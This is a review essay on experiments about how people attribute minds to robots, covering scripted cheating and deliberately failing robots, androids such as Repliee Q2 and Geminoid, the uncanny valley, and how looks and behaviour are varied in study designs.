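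In the game study, participants rated BARTHOC Jr. as a more competitive player than the laptop or the Lego arms, and about as competitive as the man, although every opponent played at random. One participant complained that the robot "always knows what I am playing". Participants were judging how their opponents played, and they saw a strategy where there was none. This is hard to explain as participants merely reporting that the robot looked human, and seems much more like the intentional stance. However, the overall test across opponents was not significant, so these pairwise differences need repeating. The opponent also made little difference to how often participants cooperated or defected, so their opinion of BARTHOC Jr. did not visibly change how they played.

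The implicit association test does not entirely avoid the problem, even though it asks no questions. People may link eyes with feeling simply because humans have both.

Studies of perspective taking come closer to testing this effect. A 9 lying on a table looks like a 6 to someone on the far side. *Good to see you R2-D2* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which people were slower to name the figure, and more likely to call it a 6, when another person was merely present on that side. Zhao and Malle (2022) found in seven studies that people also spontaneously take the perspective of humanoid robots. They did so more when the robot looked highly humanlike, and not at all when it lacked a human appearance.

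Participants in such a task don't rate anything, so their responses can't be reports of how much the robot resembles a human. But Zhao and Malle found the effect even when the humanlike figure obviously had no mind, and even when people found it eerie, as the "uncanny valley" hypothesis predicts they will when a figure looks almost human. They conclude that people carry over a habit from dealing with other people, and that a human appearance is enough to trigger it. Their result is good evidence that looks change how people respond to robots, but it is also a reason not to use perspective taking as a measure of mind attribution.

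Later experiments cast doubt on whether the appearance has to be human. In *The influence of robot appearance on visual perspective taking*, a camera had the same effect, but animal-like features did not. *People Do not Automatically Take the Level-1 Visual Perspective* (2021) reports no automatic effect of humanoid robot avatars on a simpler form of perspective taking, judging whether someone else can see an object at all. Hu and colleagues suggest this was because the figure's head and face were all one color, so participants could not easily tell where it was looking.

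Hu and colleagues then tested an agent that did not look human, a black circle with an eye and tentacles. In the experiment, 36 people pressed a left or right key according to the color of a square. When the circle both looked at the square and reached for it, people responded 5 milliseconds faster if the correct key matched the square's side from the circle's point of view. They showed no such advantage when the circle only looked or only reached.

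## Testing the effect of humanlike behavior

Hu and colleagues' black circle had an eye and tentacles, but movement alone can prompt people to describe something in mental terms, even if it has no body parts. Heider and Simmel's 1944 film showed two triangles and a circle moving in and around a box. Heider and Simmel had planned the movements so that one shape could seem to chase or hit another. Viewers made up detailed stories about the shapes and gave them personalities.

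The impression may be short-lived, however. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny et al., 2020) describes similar work by the psychologist Albert Michotte. When one square hurried away from another, his viewers thought that both were alive and had desires, but they stopped seeing the squares as agents once the movement toward a goal ended. Researchers who give people a questionnaire ten minutes after they meet a robot are asking about a more lasting impression.

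Researchers can keep a robot's body the same and change only what it does, but two actions usually differ in several ways. For example, a robot that laughs at a film moves its face, makes a humanlike sound and does both at the right moment. Any of these could affect how much of a mind people attribute to it.

### A robot that cheats

In a 2010 experiment by Elaine Short and colleagues, people played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with Nico, a humanoid robot modeled on an infant. One group played a fair game. With a second group, Nico announced three times that it had won when it had lost or tied. With a third, it did the same but also changed its hand to the winning gesture. Hart, a co-author, reports in his lecture *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics* that participants took the false announcements for a malfunction and the changed gestures for cheating. The changed gestures also made people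 more engaged and led them to attribute more agency to Nico.

Nico got the same undeserved wins either way, so the wins can't explain the difference. A robot that misreads the other player's hand might well announce the wrong winner. Switching from paper to rock on seeing scissors is harder to explain, unless the robot could tell that it was losing and was trying to win. Short and colleagues concluded that cheating implied a desire to win. In fact, a researcher was secretly controlling Nico, a technique known as Wizard of Oz.

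Yasuda and colleagues describe a 2015 follow-up by Litoiu and colleagues in which the robot cheated in every condition, whether to win, to lose, or to turn a win or a loss into a tie. People were more likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other condition, so surprise at a robot changing its hand can't be the whole explanation.

Yasuda and colleagues tested whether any rude behavior would have the same effect. They had 80 people, in four groups of 20, play 30 rounds against Nao. The first two times Nao lost between rounds 11 and 20, depending on the group, it changed its hand to win, swore, insulted the participant's playing, or, in the control group, said that it needed to stretch its hand and did so.

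| Nao's behavior | Share of the participant's words spoken in those two rounds |
|---|---|
| Cheated | 35 percent |
| Insulted the participant | 15 percent |
| Swore | 10 percent |
| Stretched its hand | 7 percent |

Someone who talked equally in every round would have spoken 7 percent of their words in those two rounds, so the stretch had no visible effect on how much people talked. Cheating had a large effect, but a person who has just lost unfairly may protest without thinking that anyone is listening. People also blame computers when they lose games and credit themselves when they win, a self-serving bias that doesn't require attributing a mind to the computer.

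The answers participants wrote after the game are better evidence. Two coders who did not know each participant's group looked for descriptions of Nao as an agent and mentions of its beliefs, intentions or desires. Both were significantly more common after cheating than after stretching. Cheating did not differ significantly from swearing or insults, so the experiment does not establish that cheating does more than an insult, although the paper's abstract emphasizes that only cheating made both more common than stretching did.

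The coding may also have favored the cheating robot. The coders would count the answer that the robot "rigged the game in his own favor" as mentioning an intention. Participants can hardly describe the cheating condition without a word such as "cheated" or "rigged", which implies intent, whereas "it stretched its hand" doesn't. Researchers could avoid this by asking about something unrelated to the game, such as whether Nao could plan a trip.

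*Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) analyzed ratings from 179 people who had no loss to resent because they only watched videos of a game. Each person saw either a man or Nao play the board game Battleship, once honestly and once moving a ship to avoid a hit. Cheating raised ratings of intentionality from 5.02 to 5.81 out of 7 for the man and from 4.91 to 5.29 for Nao. The overall effect of cheating was clear (p < .001), but the evidence that it was smaller for Nao was weak (p = .09).

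These ratings came from a single item, "intentionality", which Ullman and colleagues acknowledge may have confused people. An honest Nao scored nearly as high as an honest man, so the item may not have measured much of what separates people from robots. Participants also rated Nao as more intelligent than the man, 5.09 against 4.58, perhaps because they judged each by what they expected of a robot or a person. The change in each player's ratings is therefore more informative than the comparison between the two players.

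### A robot that fails on purpose

A robot can also seem to have intentions when it fails. The psychologist Bernard Weiner found that people judge failure differently depending on whether they think the person could have controlled it. They tend to pity a student who fails an exam after studying hard, but not one who went to parties instead. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) tested whether people also make this distinction when a robot fails.

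They made two versions of seven short videos in which Nao fails at a task. In one task, it has to put a toy giraffe in a box. It either drops the giraffe on the way, which was meant to suggest a lack of ability, or holds it securely and then throws it away, which was meant to suggest a lack of effort. Each of 63 people watched one set of videos online and rated Nao's control over the situation and its ability to make its own decisions, which together made up the agency score.

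Ratings of agency averaged 2.12 out of 5 for the robot that seemed unable and 2.80 for the one that seemed unwilling, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Ratings of experience, which here included beliefs and goals as well as emotions, also rose. This is a large effect, given that the robot had the same body in both versions. But 2.80 is still below the middle of the scale, and people still chose the lowest option for 26 percent of their answers after the second set of videos, down from 44 percent after the first.

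"Lack of effort" is an odd name for what Nao did, because a robot that throws a giraffe across the room seems to have a different goal rather than to be trying less hard to put it in the box. Van der Woerdt and Haselager did not check separately how people interpreted the videos, and they suggest that Nao may have seemed playful or stubborn. A robot that easily lifts the giraffe several times and then stops halfway would match Weiner's idea more closely.

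People also blamed the unwilling robot more (2.04 against 1.55) and were more disappointed in it, but they were not angrier with it or more eager to put it away. They may have thought it had decided for itself how to act, without seeing it as something to punish.

### Predictable and unpredictable robots

Participants found the robot that threw things less predictable, which might have raised its ratings regardless of how they judged its effort. *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) had already concluded that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes one of the paper's studies, which compared products that behaved predictably with products that did not. The measure of anthropomorphism was close to mind attribution, since it covered having a mind, beliefs, desires, intentions, free will, consciousness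 and emotions.

They think this happens because people want to understand and control what is around them, and treating a thing as if it had a mind helps them guess what it will do. Nicholas Epley, one of the researchers, gives the example of a car. Nobody thinks about its mind when it starts, but the driver gets angry at it when it doesn't. Such anger is weak evidence that people believe a thing has a mind, since few drivers would say afterwards that the car had meant to annoy them.

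Van der Woerdt and Haselager tested how much predictability could explain their results. After they adjusted for it, the two sets of videos no longer differed significantly in experience (p = .101), while the difference in agency shrank but remained significant (p = .038). They measured predictability with a single question about how much the robot had surprised participants. Participants answered it along with the other questions, so surprise might have led them to attribute a mind to Nao, or Nao might have surprised them because it seemed to have a will of its own.

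Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, propose that people who want to predict something pay more attention to its agency, while those who want company pay more attention to its experience. If so, a robot's unpredictability should mainly increase how much agency people attribute to it. In the Nao study, however, unpredictability correlated about equally with both (0.58 and 0.60). The agency and experience scores correlated at 0.85 with each other, so the study could hardly have detected such a difference.

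Other findings seem to favor predictable behavior. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test*, people exchanged glances with a partner and judged whether it was a human or a computer. When they expected the partner to cooperate, they based their judgment on whether its gaze reacted consistently to their own. A partner that looked around at random would have been less predictable and seemed less human. Participants judged who was in control, so this result conflicts only indirectly with a finding about minds in products.

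Much of the conflict disappears if we distinguish predicting an action from understanding its purpose. A player does not expect Nao to change its hand, but immediately understands what the robot gains by doing so. When the robot changed its hand to lose, the change was just as unexpected, but the robot seemed less of an agent. *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?* (Terada and Ito, 2011) also treats unexpected behavior as a cue to intention, but in a children's game where a robot could gain by acting against the player's prediction. Perhaps people attribute intentions most readily when an action departs from the machine's default behavior and still serves some purpose. Consistent reactions fit this account too, because a partner that follows your gaze seems to have noticed where you are looking.

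This account is plausible but not yet established, because none of these experiments varied surprise and purpose independently. People can also see purpose in behavior that has none, as they did with the random play in Krach and colleagues' game.

In many comparisons of "humanlike" and "machinelike" behavior, the humanlike behavior is also more varied. In *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, the robot iCub appeared to play solitaire while glancing at a second screen. The humanlike version copied a real person's varied eye and head movements, and the machinelike version repeated a single pattern. If people attribute more of a mind to the humanlike version, the reason could be that its movements were human or that they varied.

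A better test would have a robot put toys in a box under four conditions. It could take its usual route or an unusual one, and the route could avoid an obstacle or serve no visible purpose. Participants should predict each movement before they see it, since the accuracy of their predictions measures predictability better than asking them about surprise. If unpredictability is enough to make people attribute a mind to the robot, the unusual routes should raise mind ratings whether or not there is an obstacle.

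### Reacting to films and remembering preferences

In a 2022 experiment, Marchesi and colleagues had people watch three short documentary clips with iCub sitting beside them. Participants took half of the InStance Test before the clips and half after, so the researchers could see whether people had become more willing to explain iCub's behavior in mental terms. They later repeated the experiment in Singapore and reported both sets of results in Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024), *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*.

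The humanlike iCub greeted participants, asked their names, made eye contact and reacted to the climax of each clip with sadness, awe or happiness. An actor had recorded its voice, and a hidden experimenter played its greetings. The machinelike iCub announced in a synthetic voice that it was calibrating itself, made repetitive movements and beeped at the clips. Its cameras were off, so it could not make eye contact.

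| | Before (0 to 100) | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, humanlike | 41.72 | 54.08 | +12.36 |
| Italy, machinelike | 43.41 | 44.97 | +1.56 |
| Singapore, humanlike | 42.77 | 48.62 | +5.85 |
| Singapore, machinelike | 43.89 | 43.01 | -0.88 |

The change depended on the robot's behavior (p < .001 for the interaction). A few minutes with the humanlike robot moved the average Italian score from the mechanical side of the scale to the mental side. The test shows iCub in scenes unrelated to the films, so participants were not simply describing the reactions they had just seen. The two halves of the test may have differed in difficulty, but the machinelike groups also took it in halves, and their scores barely changed.

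The humanlike robot's advantage in score change was smaller in Singapore (about 7 points) than in Italy (about 11). Marchesi and colleagues found no significant effect of nationality and consider the result robust across cultures. The direction of the effect replicated, but its size may still differ between the two countries. The researchers also tested each behavior on a separate sample, and in Singapore the group with the machinelike robot was on average about eight years older, although the groups' scores before the clips were similar.

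The experiment shows that the humanlike behaviors together have an effect, but not which of them cause it. The humanlike robot had a more natural voice, was more sociable, looked at people and seemed to have feelings about the films. To isolate the effect of the reactions, researchers could give both versions the same voice, greeting, laughs and gasps, but have only one laugh and gasp at the right moments. If that version still scored higher, people would have to be responding to the apparent link between the film and the robot's reactions.

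Memory is easier to isolate, because a language model can run the same robot with or without stored information about a person. In *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) did this with Kim, a humanoid robot head. They asked participants for six personal preferences and a week later showed each of them two videos of Kim answering the same questions. For example, Kim might suggest ordering pizza in one video and ramen in the other, adding that the participant had called ramen a favorite comfort food.

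The 43 participants found Kim more sociable when it remembered them, with an average score of 4.40 out of 7, compared with 3.77 when it didn't (p < .001). That score combines ratings of how warm, likeable, trustworthy and friendly Kim seemed, and none of these qualities requires a mind. The agency score, which combines self-reliant, rational, intentional and intelligent, hardly changed, averaging 4.36 with memory and 4.25 without. A 95 percent interval for the difference, calculated from the published test, runs from about -0.14 to 0.36 points, so memory probably made little difference to perceived agency in these videos. Ratings of how alive and humanlike Kim seemed averaged 3.02 with memory and 2.78 without, but this difference was estimated less precisely, with an interval from about -0.06 to 0.54.

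Participants had filled in a form rather than telling Kim anything themselves, and the researchers had copied the answers into a database, so people could easily have thought of Kim's "memory" as a lookup. A robot that remembers something from an earlier conversation might make a stronger impression. Aschenbrenner and colleagues suspect that people would attribute more agency to Kim if it sometimes explained why it had brought up a particular memory. That would be worth testing, but the experiment would also need a version of Kim that explains its answers without remembering anything personal, to separate the effect of the explanations from that of the memory.

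### A nonverbal Turing test

In *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022) asked whether people could tell a person from a program only by the timing of a robot's button presses. They used a joint version of the Simon task. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* describes the ordinary version, in which one person presses a left or right button depending on which of two stimuli appears. People are faster when the stimulus is on the same side as the correct button. In the joint version, two partners have one button each.

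The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers had already measured how quickly and accurately people respond, and built an average human profile from the results.
2. Two participants sat in different rooms, each with an iCub as a partner, and responded to stimuli on a screen.
3. In one condition, the other participant controlled iCub's button presses remotely. In the other, a program did, using slight variations on the average profile.
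4. Participants judged whether a person or a program was controlling the robot. According to IIT's *Human-like features in robot behaviour* (2022), a press release from the Italian Institute of Technology, they had only the timing of the presses to go on.

The program's reaction times varied within the human range, but their distribution had a different shape from that of human reaction times. Two sets of times can have the same spread but different shapes, for instance if one has a few very slow responses and the other is symmetrical around its average.

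Inverse reports that participants were right 50 percent of the time when the program was in control, and Ciardo and colleagues say on this basis that the robot passed. When a person was in control, participants were right more than half the time.

These two results do not quite show that the program was indistinguishable from a person. Participants were right about the program half the time, so they mistook it for a person half the time, but they called the real person a person more often than that. Judges who could not tell the two apart would have answered "person" equally often in both conditions, as Hriscu and colleagues' participants nearly did. Ciardo and colleagues themselves conclude that people were sensitive to humanness. The shape of the distribution may have helped participants recognize the person, or something else about the timing may have, such as a pause after a mistake.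 A stricter test would compare how often judges answer "person" in the two conditions and set in advance how large a difference still counts as passing.

Even a perfect result would cover only the robot's timing. The robot did not have to speak, recognize a face or pick anything up, and the participant could not test whether it could. In Harnad's terms, the experiment is much closer to a test of a toy model than to T3. It shows that a simple program can come close to human timing in a task where timing is the only evidence.

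The experiment also does not show that people attributed a mind to iCub. As in Hriscu and colleagues' study, participants were judging who controlled the robot. To measure mind attribution, the researchers would have to tell every participant that a program was in control, vary the timing, and ask what iCub itself could notice, intend or feel.

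## Testing androids that look human but may not move like humans

In Ciardo and colleagues' test, iCub pressed its button almost like a person but looked like a machine. Androids, by contrast, often look more human than they act, so researchers can use them to study what happens when looks and behavior don't match.

In 2006, Karl MacDorman and the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro argued that androids would make good laboratory equipment for studying people. Scientific American's *Android Science* quotes MacDorman calling an android "a kind of ultimate experimental apparatus and test bed". An experimenter can program an android to give a hundred participants exactly the same smile, which an actor can't do. A virtual agent is just as easy to control, but it isn't in the room. Early results also suggested that only a machine that looks very human draws the full range of responses people have to one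 another.

An android's usefulness in these experiments depends on how well it moves. The android Repliee Q2, which Ishiguro and his collaborators modeled on a real woman, can move only its head and upper body, and cannot exactly match the dynamics of human movement. Experimenters can therefore use it to combine humanlike looks with mechanical movement, but to show human movement they have to use a person, who will differ from the android in other small ways.

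### Taking an android for a person

In one test, Ishiguro showed people a female android for two seconds and asked them to note the color of its clothes. He wanted to know whether they would notice that it was not a person. Scientific American reports that about 70 percent noticed when the android kept still and that fewer did when it made small movements.

Ishiguro called the test the Total Turing Test, Harnad's original term for T3, but it is nearly the reverse of what Harnad wanted. Two seconds is long enough to judge a candidate's looks, which T3 disregards, but far too short to test what it can do. The 70 percent result is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Some people who glimpse a real woman in a robotics laboratory will probably say she is an android, and some who are concentrating on the color of a dress would not notice that a mannequin was wearing it. Testing a woman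 and a mannequin in the same way would show how much the android itself contributed to the result.

People outside a laboratory have less reason to be suspicious. *The Uncanny in the Wild* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2014) studied unscripted encounters with Geminoid HI-1, an android copy of Ishiguro, in a public café. In the first results, almost half of the people took it for a human. Those who recognized it as a robot showed more interest than negative emotion, and explored what it could do.

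A café makes it easier for an android to pass as human, because a man sitting quietly at a table hardly has to do anything. Some visitors who "mistook" Geminoid for a person may never have thought about it, since people seldom wonder whether a stranger at the next table is real.

Mistaking a robot for a human is different from attributing a mind to a robot. A café visitor who takes Geminoid for a man will assume that he has thoughts and feelings, as she does with everyone else there. When she learns that it is a robot, she may drop that assumption completely or still feel that it is watching her. Only the mind she attributes to Geminoid once she knows it is a robot is comparable to the minds people attribute to iCub or Nao, which nobody mistakes for people.

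A researcher could measure this by asking visitors what the android can notice, intend and feel, then telling them what it is and asking again. People like to appear consistent, so their first answers might influence their second. Another group should therefore answer only after being told what it is.

People often look away from the person they are talking to while thinking. According to Scientific American, they did the same with Repliee, and Ishiguro and his associates consider this another possible measure of how humanlike an android is. It doesn't require anyone to mistake the android for a person, but it would need a comparison with a plainly mechanical robot, because people might look away from anything with eyes, or just to concentrate.

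### The same machine without its skin

In *The thing that should not be*, Saygin, Chaminade and colleagues (2012) used the android Repliee Q2 to separate looks from movement. They filmed it performing eight actions, such as drinking from a cup, wiping a table and waving. Then they removed as much of its surface as they could, covered the silicone they could not remove, and filmed the exposed machine making the same programmed movements. Finally, they asked the woman the android was modeled on to watch each action and perform it naturally, and filmed her.

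Twenty people watched the two-second clips in a brain scanner, and the researchers analyzed data from 19. Everyone had already seen each clip once and knew which figures were robots, so uncertainty about what the android was did not cause any special response to it.

The researchers used repetition suppression, the tendency of a brain area to respond less when it processes the same thing twice. Each clip was equally likely to be new or a repeat of the one before. How much an area's response drops from new clips to repeats indicates how sensitive it is to what the clips show. This drop is also less likely than the overall response to reflect differences in contrast or lighting between the clips.

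The main result came from the anterior intraparietal sulcus, an area on each side of the brain that helps people perceive actions. The table gives the drop as a percentage of the scanner signal.

| | Moves like a human | Moves like a machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks human** | Woman: 0.42 left, 0.39 right | Android: 0.81 left, 0.93 right |
| **Looks like a machine** | Not tested | Exposed robot: 0.30 left, 0.22 right |

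The drop was about twice as large for the android as for the woman. The gap between the android and the exposed robot was even larger, although the two machines moved identically. Saygin and colleagues explain this as a prediction error. They propose that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and responds more strongly when a prediction fails. People learn over a lifetime that things that look human also move like humans. The woman and the exposed robot both moved as their looks suggested, but the android didn't. A repeated clip is easier to predict, so the response falls most when the initial error was largest. The android's new clips also produced a stronger response than the other figures' did, as this explanation implies.

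A simpler possible explanation for the same three results is that the area responds more to human looks and more to mechanical movement, whether or not the two match. If these two effects add up, the figures for the missing condition, a machine that moves like a human, would be -0.09 on the left and -0.32 on the right. The prediction-error account implies large positive figures, because looks and movement would clash there too. Negative values would mean that the area responded more to repeats than to new clips, which happened only in the primary visual cortex in this study. The simpler explanation therefore seems less likely, but ruling it out would require testing the fourth condition.

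Looks alone mattered in one body-sensitive area on the left side of the brain, where the drop was larger for the android (1.20) and the woman (1.08) than for the exposed robot (0.51). None of these figures measures mind attribution or unease, and a prediction error in this sense is not the same as conscious surprise. Saygin and colleagues suggest that such errors may help explain why androids disturb people, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish a causal link. *Subthalamic nucleus detects unnatural android movement*, a later brain study, describes the effect of movement on uncanny feelings as relatively unexplored.

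### The uncanny valley

In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots better the more human they look, until the robots look almost human. Liking then drops sharply, and it recovers only when nobody can tell the robot from a person. This drop is called the "uncanny valley". Mori thought movement would deepen it, making a moving android more disturbing than the same android standing still. He based these ideas on personal experience and conjecture, without data.

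*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara et al., 2022) tested the idea by pooling 131 evaluations of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. All the studies used the Godspeed scales for anthropomorphism and likeability, so the researchers could plot one against the other. Likeability rose with human likeness and then leveled off without dropping.

This is weak evidence against the uncanny valley, because hardly any of the robots were humanlike enough to fall into it. A third of the evaluations were of Nao. Average anthropomorphism scores ranged from 1.20 to 4.14 out of 5, with a median of 2.61, and very few were above 3.5. The curve flattens at about 4, where there were almost no robots. The researchers conclude that they can neither confirm nor reject a drop for androids.

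They reject Mori's claim about movement, which seems premature. Moving robots scored 0.35 points higher than static ones for human likeness but were no more likeable, and movement did not significantly change the shape of the curve. But only 19 of the evaluations were of static robots, and the coders often disagreed about whether a robot had moved. Their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The first author settled the disagreements, but coding this unreliable may easily hide a real effect.

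Researchers have found the uncanny valley more readily when they used suitable figures. In *Understanding the Uncanny*, a 2017 experiment, 72 people viewed pictures of 60 robots and humans, and the results showed a clear valley among existing humanoid robots. Both unusual features and doubt about whether a figure was human made people more averse to it. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) included 72 studies and confirmed a significant effect.

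The two meta-analyses had different aims and covered different studies. Mara and colleagues included only studies that used real robots, or recordings or photographs of them. They excluded morphed faces like those Martini and colleagues used when they found a threshold for mind ratings. Diel and colleagues aimed to compare the ways researchers produce humanlike figures and measure people's reactions. Together, the findings make it likely that some nearly human figures disturb people, but they are weaker evidence of how people react to an android in the same room. Mara and colleagues note that a 2009 experiment comparing Ishiguro with Geminoid HI-1 found no drop in acceptance.

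### Does the unease come from attributing feelings?

The uncanny valley concerns how much people like a robot, and a person can find an android creepy without attributing a mind to it. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed that a humanlike robot is unnerving because its looks lead people to attribute experience to it, and people expect machines to lack experience. On their account, attributing agency to a robot should not have this effect, since people are used to machines that do things.

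In the first experiment, people watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot. One group saw its face, and the other saw only the wiring at its back. Average unease on a five-point scale was 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. People who saw the face also gave the robot higher ratings for experience, measured here as the capacity to feel pain and fear (1.71 against 1.30), but ratings of agency did not differ significantly. In a statistical test, perceived experience appeared to account for part of the difference in unease.

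Both ratings came after the video, so the test can't show which caused which. The unease was slight, on a scale where 1 meant "not at all". Filming a robot from behind hides its eyes and expressions as well as its likeness to a human, and a friendly cartoon face might also have raised the experience ratings. Gray and Wegner recognized that the evidence was correlational, so they changed perceived experience directly in two further experiments.

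In one experiment, 45 people read about a supercomputer that was either just very powerful, able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions, or able to plan and control itself. In the other, 44 people read about a man who was either normal, unable to feel, or unable to plan. The table shows average unease out of 5.

| | Ordinary | Experience changed | Agency changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer that gains a capacity | 1.22 | 3.27 | 1.36 |
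| Man who loses a capacity | 1.88 | 2.88 | 1.98 |

Changing experience made people uneasy in both experiments, while changing agency had no significant effect on unease. The description of the computer's feelings raised ratings of its experience by 3.50 points, while the description of its planning raised ratings of its agency by only 2.14. This difference can't explain the result, because unease rose by about 0.6 for each point of experience and less than 0.1 for each point of agency.

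The computer had no human features, so the experiment shows that a machine said to feel can be unnerving even if it doesn't look human, but not that this is what bothers people about androids. Gray and Wegner acknowledge that familiarity may also matter. They expected a chatbot that conveyed emotions to be unnerving because it would seem to feel. Many people now talk to such chatbots, so the experiment is worth repeating.

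Later work partly supports Gray and Wegner. In four online experiments, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) had people read about a new generation of robots. People found the robots eeriest when they were described as able to feel, less eerie when described as able to plan, and least eerie when described only as tools. Agency can therefore also cause unease, and Gray and Wegner's groups of about 15 people may have been too small to detect this effect.

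Other results suggest that aversion to robots may have causes other than the minds people perceive in them. Grundke's doctoral dissertation reports two online experiments, with 559 and 396 participants, in which people watched videos of a human harming a robot. The researchers predicted that people's aversion to the robot would depend on the mental capacities they attributed to it, but the aversion came from the robot's apparent incompetence and failure instead. Gray and Wegner themselves point out that monkeys also show an uncanny valley, which makes it unlikely that perceived minds are always responsible.

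Androids may also disturb people because they first seem to have a mind and then seem to lose it. Wang, Cheong and colleagues (2020), in *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*, tested this against the idea that people become uneasy because they attribute a mind to the android. They varied how long people saw human, android and mechanical-looking faces, and asked how alive the faces seemed. Neuroscience News' *Why Human-Like Robots Elicit Uncanny Feelings* reports that the longer people looked at an android's face, the less alive it seemed. This fits the idea that people first see an android as a person and then change their minds. But a face can seem alive without seeming able to feel pain, so the result is only indirect evidence against Gray and Wegner.

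The two explanations may apply to different situations. People who watched Kaspar knew from the start that it was a robot, and any sign of feeling would have conflicted with that knowledge. Someone who at first mistakes an android for a woman has the opposite experience, closer to that of the participants who read about a man who could not feel. The 2024 paper *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes a broader theory in which people expect a robot that looks human to behave like a human, and find it eerie when it doesn't. This theory would cover mechanical movement as well as missing feelings. To test these ideas against each other, researchers would need to vary whether participants know in advance that they are looking at an android, and measure perceived experience and unease at several points during the encounter.

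### A robot that people took for a costume

In November 2025, the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented a humanoid robot called IRON, which walked down the stage like a fashion model. Many people online insisted that it was a woman in disguise, according to City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot*. The next morning, XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, released a video of the robot's inner workings. That evening, the company switched IRON on in front of an audience and cut open the covering on its leg to show the machinery, a demonstration also covered in Live Science's *Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly*. *XPENG Cuts Open Its Lifelike IRON Robot on Stage* (Jungco, 2025) attributes the suspicion to the robot's fluid movements.

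IRON resembles the condition that Saygin and colleagues did not test, a body that looks like a robot's but moves like a human's. Some viewers explained the mismatch by deciding that IRON was a woman in a costume, so they attributed a mind to the woman they imagined inside rather than to the robot. The episode suggests that human movement can make people doubt that a machine is a machine. However, nobody counted how many viewers had doubts, and a topic can trend online because a minority is loud or because others find the theory funny.

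The demonstration ruled out a person inside the robot, but not one controlling it from somewhere else.

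## Varying looks, behavior and presence in the same study

XPeng's audience saw IRON with one body and one way of walking, so nobody can tell from the episode how much of their suspicion came from each. Most experiments have a similar limitation. Broadbent and colleagues changed the face on a robot's screen and measured agency and experience, while Marchesi and colleagues changed how iCub reacted to films and measured how people explained photographs of it. Both changes may matter, but the two studies used different robots, samples and scales, so we can't tell from them which matters more.

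### What a crossed design can show

In a crossed design, every version of one factor appears with every version of the other. Suppose researchers build four versions of a robot and get these average mind ratings out of 7:

| | Mechanical behavior | Humanlike behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical looks | 2 | 3 |
| Humanlike looks | 4 | 5 |

Humanlike looks add two points whichever way the robot behaves, and humanlike behavior adds one point whichever way it looks. If the last figure were 7 instead of 5, humanlike behavior would add one point for the mechanical-looking robot and three for the humanlike one. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it means that behavior has no single weight. The general form is:

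rating = a + b₁ × looks + b₂ × behavior + b₃ × looks × behavior

Looks and behavior are each coded 0 for the mechanical version and 1 for the humanlike one. In the table, a is 2, b₁ is 2, b₂ is 1 and b₃, the interaction, is 0.

The experimenter chooses which two levels of each factor to compare, and that choice affects the size of the effect. With Martini and colleagues' morphed pictures, a comparison of the wired robot head with the humanoid one would suggest that looks hardly matter, while a comparison of the humanoid with a nearly human face would suggest that they matter a great deal. A finding that looks matter more than behavior can therefore mean only that one particular change in looks had a larger effect than one particular change in behavior.

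A study that compares only the most extreme versions of a behavior can miss its effect. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), 193 students chatted with a scripted AI counselor called Cure, whose picture showed either a woman or a faceless device. Cure gave plain facts, passed on a painful experience that someone else had told it about, or described the experience and the hurt as its own. Social presence, which here included whether Cure seemed to have real emotions, was highest for the secondhand story. It did not differ significantly between the plain facts and the personal confession (p = .617), so a study with only those two versions could have missed the effect of disclosure on social presence.

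The best amount of disclosure also seemed to depend on the picture. When it showed the device, social presence and intimacy peaked at the secondhand story and then fell, but when it showed the woman, ratings generally rose as Cure disclosed more. The peak needs to be replicated, because Jang and colleagues removed 21 suspicious responses from the condition in which it appeared. Cure was a chatbot with a still picture, so the result is more useful as a warning about design than as evidence about robots.

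### A humanlike face and a reliable gaze

*You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine* (Abubshait and Wiese, 2017), the best-known study to vary looks and behavior independently, showed participants faces on a monitor. The faces were two blends of a man's face and a robot's head, one 20 percent human and the other 80 percent. On each trial the face looked left or right, and half a second later a letter appeared on one side. Participants pressed a key to say whether it was an F or a T.

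Each participant did 160 trials with each face. Both faces looked toward the letter's position 80 percent of the time for one group and 50 percent of the time for the other, for whom the gaze was useless as a clue. Before and after each set of trials, participants answered "Do you think this agent has a mind?" on an eight-point scale.

| Mind rating | 20 percent human | 80 percent human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
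| Before the task | 3.14 | 6.18 | 3.04 |
| After the task | 3.63 | 5.29 | 1.66 |

Looks had a large effect on mind ratings both times (p < .001), while the reliability of the gaze had no significant effect, even after the task (p = .28). In the gaze-following task, people responded faster when the letter appeared where the face was looking. This advantage was larger with the reliable gaze (26.4 milliseconds) than with the random one (15.4 milliseconds; p = .024), but how human the face looked had no significant effect on it (p = .67). Abubshait and Wiese conclude that looks have more influence on attitudes, while behavior has more influence on performance.

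That is a fair description of their results, but it is weak support for a general rule about mind attribution. The study varied behavior only by changing how well a gaze predicted where a letter would appear. Nobody told participants about the difference, and each group saw only one kind of gaze. Laughing at a film or cheating at a game would have been a much stronger manipulation. The difference in looks, by contrast, was large. The two faces were 20 and 80 percent human, and Martini and colleagues found that mind ratings climb within that range.

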